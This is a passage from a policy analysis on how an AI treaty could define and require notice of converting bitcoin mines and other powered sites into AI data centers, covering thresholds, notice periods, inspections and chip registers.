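| An owner replaces old GPUs with faster ones | Yes, if the increase is large enough | The rule measures computing power, not electricity |
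| A site was converted before the rule began | No | It belongs in the baseline declaration |

#### A few GPUs in a large mine

The threshold shouldn't be a share of the site, as the 5 percent case shows. Five percent of a 10 MW mine's power could run only a small AI cluster, but the same share of the 700 MW connection at Riot's Rockdale campus could run chips equivalent to about 28,000 H100s. These figures assume that two-thirds of the power reaches the computers and use Epoch AI's ratio for Helios. On the same assumptions, converting 5 percent of a mine would reach the draft threshold if the mine were larger than about 25 MW.

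#### An empty hall

The definition is weakest for halls that owners build before they have a tenant. An owner could claim to be preparing a hall for ordinary computing, then sign an AI contract when the building is ready. The treaty could presume that a hall designed for more than 30 kilowatts per rack, roughly the practical limit of air cooling, is for AI chips unless the owner shows otherwise. It could exempt other dense computing. But the presumption would miss air-cooled halls like IREN's, where the first evidence of AI use might be a contract or an order for chips.

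#### Several owners

Counting everything on adjoining land together prevents an owner from avoiding notice by putting each building in a separate company, but it can also affect unrelated companies. If two neighbors each install chips equivalent to 600 H100s, the second takes the site over the threshold, perhaps without knowing what the first has installed, so a government agency would have to track the combined total.

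The rule would not combine two sites several miles apart, even if a fast fiber link allowed both to be used for the same training run. Counting all linked sites together would solve this problem, but a cloud company's whole national network could then count as one site. A register of chips would be a better way to find small sites that are being used together.

#### Growth in small steps

An owner with chips equivalent to 900 H100s would have to give notice before adding another 200, because the total would be 1,100. Spacing the additions three years apart, the interval in the EPA's policy, would not avoid this. After the first notice, the 10 percent rule keeps large sites from reporting every minor delivery. Helios, with the equivalent of 160,000 H100s, would have to add another 16,000 before the growth counted as a further change of use, which is far more than the threshold for a new site.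 That may be acceptable if inspectors already have access to Helios and regular reports cover smaller additions, but it would be too generous without those checks.

Replacing failed chips with the same model would not require notice. Replacing them with newer chips could, even if the owner called the work routine and the electricity bill stayed the same. Changes would be measured from the last reported total, so the treaty body wouldn't have to decide whether the replacement was routine.

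#### From graphics to AI

GPUs can switch from graphics to AI with a change of software, so a notice after the switch would be too late. Counting the chips from the beginning avoids this problem. It also spares companies that rent out computing from reporting every new customer. However, a film studio or scientific laboratory with enough powerful GPUs would have to report them even if it never trained an AI model. The rule would not cover GPUs too weak to count as AI chips.

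The treaty body might still want to know if a site switched from serving finished models to training new ones, but that is a matter for workload monitoring. If it counted as a change of use, a flexible data center would have to file a new notice every time it switched workloads.

#### Conversions before the rule

A site already running AI when the regime begins should appear in the baseline declaration. The chemical weapons treaty similarly required states to declare plants that had switched to civilian work decades earlier. A project whose owner has signed a contract but hasn't installed the chips is a harder case. New York's bill would exempt projects already under construction, which is understandable because the bill could stop them from getting permits. A duty to report does much less harm to existing investments, so the same exemption would be hard to justify.

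It would also be a large exemption, because former miners have nearly 5 GW of critical IT load under contract but not yet running. A regime that started now and counted only new contracts could miss all of that capacity as it came online. To cover it, the draft would need another sentence treating every unfinished commitment as if it were made on the regime's first day.

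## What notice, information and checks could a conversion rule require?

A conversion rule could require an owner to report within two weeks of committing to house AI chips, and then to keep the chips switched off until inspectors have visited or 60 days have passed. Published proposals for AI agreements already include chip registers, inspections and notice of shipments. But these duties don't begin until chips are involved, so they would give only about a month's warning of a converted bitcoin mine.

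### What the published proposals cover

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, wrote the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban large training runs, so it goes much further than a notification regime. Article V would require states to keep every "covered chip cluster" at a site they have declared to the treaty's technical body. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a single modern AI rack exceeds the threshold.

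The draft's definition of AI chips includes hardware that was built for other purposes but "can be effectively repurposed". That would cover the GPUs in an old Ethereum mine but not bitcoin mining machines.

Under the draft, states would have 120 days to register their clusters, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move. At Colossus, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. On that schedule, the draft would give about 33 days' warning before a converted mine started training, plus any time the chips spent in transit.

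Neither the definitions nor Article V covers a site that has no AI chips yet, so an owner could sign a lease, remove the mining machines and install new cooling without telling the technical body. The draft would still let that body refuse the chip shipment later. The body could also make a state consolidate its chips into fewer facilities, which would keep the state from scattering them across dozens of converted mines.

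MIRI's researchers suggest in an appendix that inspectors might visit all aluminum smelters to make sure nobody has secretly refitted them as data centers. In another appendix, they imagine the United States and China exchanging confidential lists of data center locations and capacities before any treaty exists. Because these lists would be annual, a conversion could begin and end between two of them.

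Baker and colleagues propose that organizations declare the large AI clusters they own and how they use them. A cluster is large if it has "the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips", so a mine would have nothing to declare until it had the chips. They leave open how often checks would happen. They expect that disguising a data center as another kind of facility would cost more and involve more people who might report it. This is less reassuring for a mine, which already has a large power supply and a reason to give off heat.

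Scher and Thiergart define data centers as buildings, or parts of buildings, that "primarily house computer systems", which would probably include a bitcoin mine. They conclude that an agreement would benefit from tracking chips from the factory and from monitoring "data center construction", a phrase that, read literally, doesn't cover refitting an existing building.

### Mining and AI on the same site

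In Article V of its draft, MIRI also asks states to "avoid co-locating AI chips with non-ancillary non-AI computer hardware" at declared sites. Here "co-locating" means housing the two kinds of hardware together, not building a data center beside a power plant. Keeping them apart is meant to make it easier to check what the AI chips are doing. MIRI cites a rule in the 1991 START I treaty that kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites for a similar reason.

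This clause would have been a problem for Lake Mariner, because TeraWulf kept mining there while it added AI buildings. Core Scientific, which keeps some mines running during conversion to meet its power commitments, might have to stop mining earlier than it wants.

MIRI's commentary concedes that separating AI from other computing isn't strictly necessary and may be more trouble than it is worth. The case for separation is especially weak at mines. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator could make other computing easier to distinguish from AI by running it on chips that aren't specialized for AI, and Bitcoin mining machines already use such chips. A site that combines mining and AI is therefore easier to check than a data center where the same GPUs switch between AI and scientific work. Separate buildings and electricity meters for mining and AI would probably be enough.

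### A baseline of powered sites

The scheme in the rest of this section is a sketch, not existing law or a published proposal. It starts with a baseline declaration, in which each state would list:

- every site with AI chips above the treaty's threshold, including unfinished commitments;
- every bitcoin mine or ordinary data center with at least 10 MW of gross power, whether or not it is running;
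- every other site with a working connection of at least 100 MW, including dormant smelters and power plants.

The threshold is lower for mines and data centers because their owners may need to change little to convert them. At the usual ratios, 10 MW could run about 2,500 GPUs. Entries for sites without AI chips could list only the location, owner, connection size and present use.

The thresholds would need regular review. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, a 10 MW site could do as much computing as a 41 MW site does today.

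Even the United States doesn't yet have a complete official list of its data centers. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that data centers could use 11.8 percent of the country's electricity in 2030. They calculate this from expected equipment shipments and models of each device's power use, rather than from reports by individual sites.

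The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, is trying to fill this gap. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced pilot studies of 196 companies in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, D.C. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) objected that the pilots were voluntary and could cover as few as one data center per company.

On November 27, EIA proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of filers at about 1,400. If each spent a 40-hour week on the form, the total would be 56,000 hours, or about 28 people working full time for a year. That is a modest amount of work for a national baseline of data centers, although checking the answers would add to it.

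The survey might still miss the sites that matter most for conversions. In a letter about the pilots, EIA defined a data center as a building, or part of one, "primarily housing computer servers and associated IT equipment". A bitcoin mine might qualify, but an empty smelter or a retired power plant wouldn't. The proposal is open for comment until January 26, 2027, so the final survey could change.

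Other American measures would collect information from utilities. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a bill that Congress passed on December 1. The bill would make EIA add computing sites of all kinds to Form 861, which utilities file each year. According to the same report, FERC has approved a plan for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. These sources could identify working mines without any reporting by the miners. They could still miss a dormant site that uses almost no electricity, so utilities would need to report the size of each connection as well as the power used.

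Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked EIA to go further and require annual reports from data centers and "other large energy consumers", according to *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (2026), from Warren's office. Those reports would be closer to a baseline of powered sites, because they could include working smelters and factories.

Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report each year. Operators report by May 15 on the previous calendar year, so an AI site that opened in June could run for 11 months before its first report. The EU exempts data centers used for defense and civil protection, which are among the sites that rival states would most want to see in an AI treaty's baseline.

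In early 2024, EIA ordered US cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, under an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment. The mining company Riot and a Texas industry group sued, and EIA dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The government's count of 137 mining sites didn't depend on that survey, which suggests that a state could start its baseline from existing records and ask owners only to correct them.

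### How long the notice period can be

A baseline shows where conversions could happen, but the treaty body also needs to know when one is coming. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 180 days is an obvious model for the notice period. The table shows when an owner would have to report if the period ended on the day the AI chips first ran. Day 0 is the start of the conversion work.

| Project | Length of work | 180 days' notice due | 60 days' notice due |
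|---|---|---|---|
| An 18-month refit | 548 days | Day 368 | Day 488 |
| Helios, first phase | About 400 days | Day 220 | Day 340 |
| One hall at Denton | About 240 days | Day 60 | Day 180 |
| Colossus 1 | 122 days | 58 days before work | Day 62 |
| Chips moved into a finished hall | 19 days | 161 days before the first rack | 41 days before the first rack |

A 180-day notice period fits easily within an 18-month refit. For a four-month refit, the owner would have to give notice two months before starting work to avoid a delay. If the owner gave notice on the first day of work, the finished data center would stand idle for 58 days. At a 100 MW mine with $1.9 billion of GPUs, the cost of the GPUs spread over five years is about $1 million a day, so the delay would cost about $60 million.

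Companies might respond by filing notices for every project they were considering, which would make the real conversions hard to identify. They might also ignore the rule. A shorter minimum period would avoid most of these problems, but on its own it would lose the longer warning that companies could give for most projects.

The rule could therefore set two time limits. The owner would report within 14 days of the commitment that counts as a change of use, such as a signed contract or an equipment order. The chips could not run until 60 days after the report, unless inspectors finished their visit sooner. After that, the owner could switch on the chips even if the inspectors never came, so the treaty body couldn't block a project by delaying.

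At Black Pearl, a notice 14 days after Cipher announced its Amazon lease would have come 257 days before the first delivery. At Colossus, a notice two weeks after work began would have left 108 days, enough for the 60-day wait without delaying the project. The rule could delay someone who brought chips to a finished hall with no earlier commitment, but companies usually have to order AI chips well before delivery, and the order would already have started the notice period.

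The owner should also report any change of more than a week to the planned start date. Cipher disclosed the earlier delivery date at Black Pearl only after delivery had begun.

### What the notice should contain

A notice needs enough detail for inspectors to plan a visit and recognize a discrepancy when they arrive.

| Information | Use |
|---|---|
| Location, site boundary and buildings | Match the notice to the baseline, even if the owner has changed |
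| Owner, operator, tenant and owner of the chips | Find out who controls the building and who can move the chips |
| Gross power and critical IT load | Estimate the most chips the site could run |
| Planned number and type of AI chips | Give inspectors a total to check |
| Other computers staying on the site | Separate mining from AI |
| Dates of the work, first chip delivery and first use | Schedule the visit |

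The power figures can be used to check the chip count. Suppose an owner reports 67 MW of critical IT load but only 10,000 GPUs of the type IREN is installing for Microsoft. Those GPUs need about 26 MW, so the owner would have to explain the other 41 MW. It might be for a later phase or ordinary computing, and inspectors could check that explanation during the visit.

The treaty body wouldn't need to know the rent, the names of the tenant's customers or the models they plan to train. The owner could report serial numbers when the chips ship, because it often won't know them when it signs a contract.

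### A visit before the chips run

Inspectors could verify the count by checking a random sample of chips against the register, as Scher and Thiergart propose. If 5 percent of 25,000 declared GPUs were missing, a sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one missing GPU. If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance.

Checking a sample of the declared chips can reveal missing chips but not undeclared ones, which may be the greater worry at a half-converted mine. An owner could declare one hall accurately and install more GPUs in an old mining building next door. Inspectors would therefore have to enter every building inside the site boundary, including those the owner says are still used for mining, and compare metered electricity use with the equipment they see.

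Baker and colleagues also recommend a practice from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors visit during construction to confirm that a building has no hidden rooms. In a refit, the walls are already there, so inspectors would need the original plans. They should also visit before new equipment blocks their view, so one visit near the end might not be enough for a large site.

Inspecting only former mines looks manageable. Chemical weapons inspectors spend about eight inspector-days on an ordinary plant. At that rate, one visit for each of the roughly 20 AI deals that miners had signed by July 2026 would take about 170 inspector-days. A threshold as low as 1,000 H100s would add many smaller sites, and the treaty would presumably cover new data centers too.

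Checking every site in the baseline would be much more work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW. Visiting each one once would take about 4,200 inspector-days, more than the chemical weapons inspectors used for all their inspections in 2024. Inspectors would therefore have to start with the largest AI sites and check most of the others from satellite images and utility records.

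MIRI's draft shows how easily a schedule can become unrealistic. Article V gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s. According to a table in the appendix, states would register clusters of 10,000 on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but not clusters of 16 until the second year.

### Reports after the conversion

The 90-day update interval in MIRI's draft is reasonable for sites with AI chips. A yearly update would be enough for a mine or factory that hasn't changed. Owners of mixed sites could add separate meter readings for mining and AI, which inspectors could compare with the site's mining output.

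An owner should report without waiting for the next update when the site is sold, when its AI chips are removed, or when new chips bring it to the threshold for another change of use. If the owner goes back to mining, the site should stay in the baseline, because the power and cooling already in place would make a second conversion much faster than the first.

### If every chip is on a register, why track sites?

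Scher and Thiergart make a strong case for tracking chips instead of buildings. One reason is the risk that developers will spread training over many small sites. Another is that inspectors who visit a data center will end up looking for AI chips anyway. Chips are also easier to follow from the start, since fewer than 20 factories make them.

A complete chip register with approval of every shipment would make a site rule less important. But under MIRI's timetable, the treaty body would still have only about a month to prepare for a new site. The site rule proposed here would have given it more than eight months at Black Pearl. That time matters because inspectors may need to see the building before it is full, and the state and the treaty body may disagree about access.

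The register is also unlikely to be complete at first. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of AI chips were already in use and that they knew of no central tracking of them. MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is about the number xAI had at Colossus when it opened in 2024. A list of powered sites would give inspectors places to look for chips missing from the register.

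If negotiators could agree on only a chip register or a site list, they should choose the register, because it also covers chips spread over small sites. But a site list is much cheaper to start, and a state can compile most of it before a treaty exists.

### The burden on companies with no link to AI

The baseline would include many businesses that will never house AI chips. Scher and Thiergart raise this objection to a rule that would make states declare every data center above 5 MW. When they wrote, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI, and some of the sites run classified government networks. A list that also included factories would cover even more unrelated businesses.

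This is a good reason to avoid a low threshold for ordinary industry, but a weaker objection to the 100 MW limit, especially if utilities supply the list. A smelter's owner might only have to confirm one entry a year and wouldn't face routine inspections.

A 100 MW limit would leave sites like the Memphis factory out of the baseline, so the duty to report a conversion must apply to every site, listed or not. For an unlisted site, the treaty body would have no earlier entry to compare with the notice. If the owner failed to report, the body would have to rely on the chip register, satellite images or somebody in the area to learn of the conversion.

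### Commercial plans and security

Early notice could expose a company's plans to rivals, or let a landowner raise the price of a neighboring plot. It would add less exposure for listed companies in the United States, which usually must disclose a major contract within four business days. Investors would therefore normally know about a large lease before a 14-day notice was due. The notice would reveal more about private companies. For both kinds of company, it would also add detail about the chips, since published contracts rarely give their number and type.

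The treaty body could reduce the risk by keeping notices confidential. Most governments would see only the location, size and starting date, while inspectors assigned to the site would see the rest. Some risk would remain, because officials can leak or trade on what they know, and even a short entry can reveal that a company is expanding.

Military risk is harder to dismiss because an adversary could use a list of data centers to choose targets, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. They consider such lists less sensitive than declarations of how the chips are used, which could contain the models themselves. They also note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

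But MIRI counts it as an advantage that AI chips gathered into declared sites are easier to "disable if necessary". A government would therefore have reason to worry about declaring a site. Governments should worry least about large commercial campuses like Helios, whose locations are already public, and most about state-owned mines and military data centers, which company filings are least likely to reveal. A treaty could let states withhold building plans and security details until an inspector arrived, but letting them withhold the locations of these sites would reopen the gap that the rule is meant to close.
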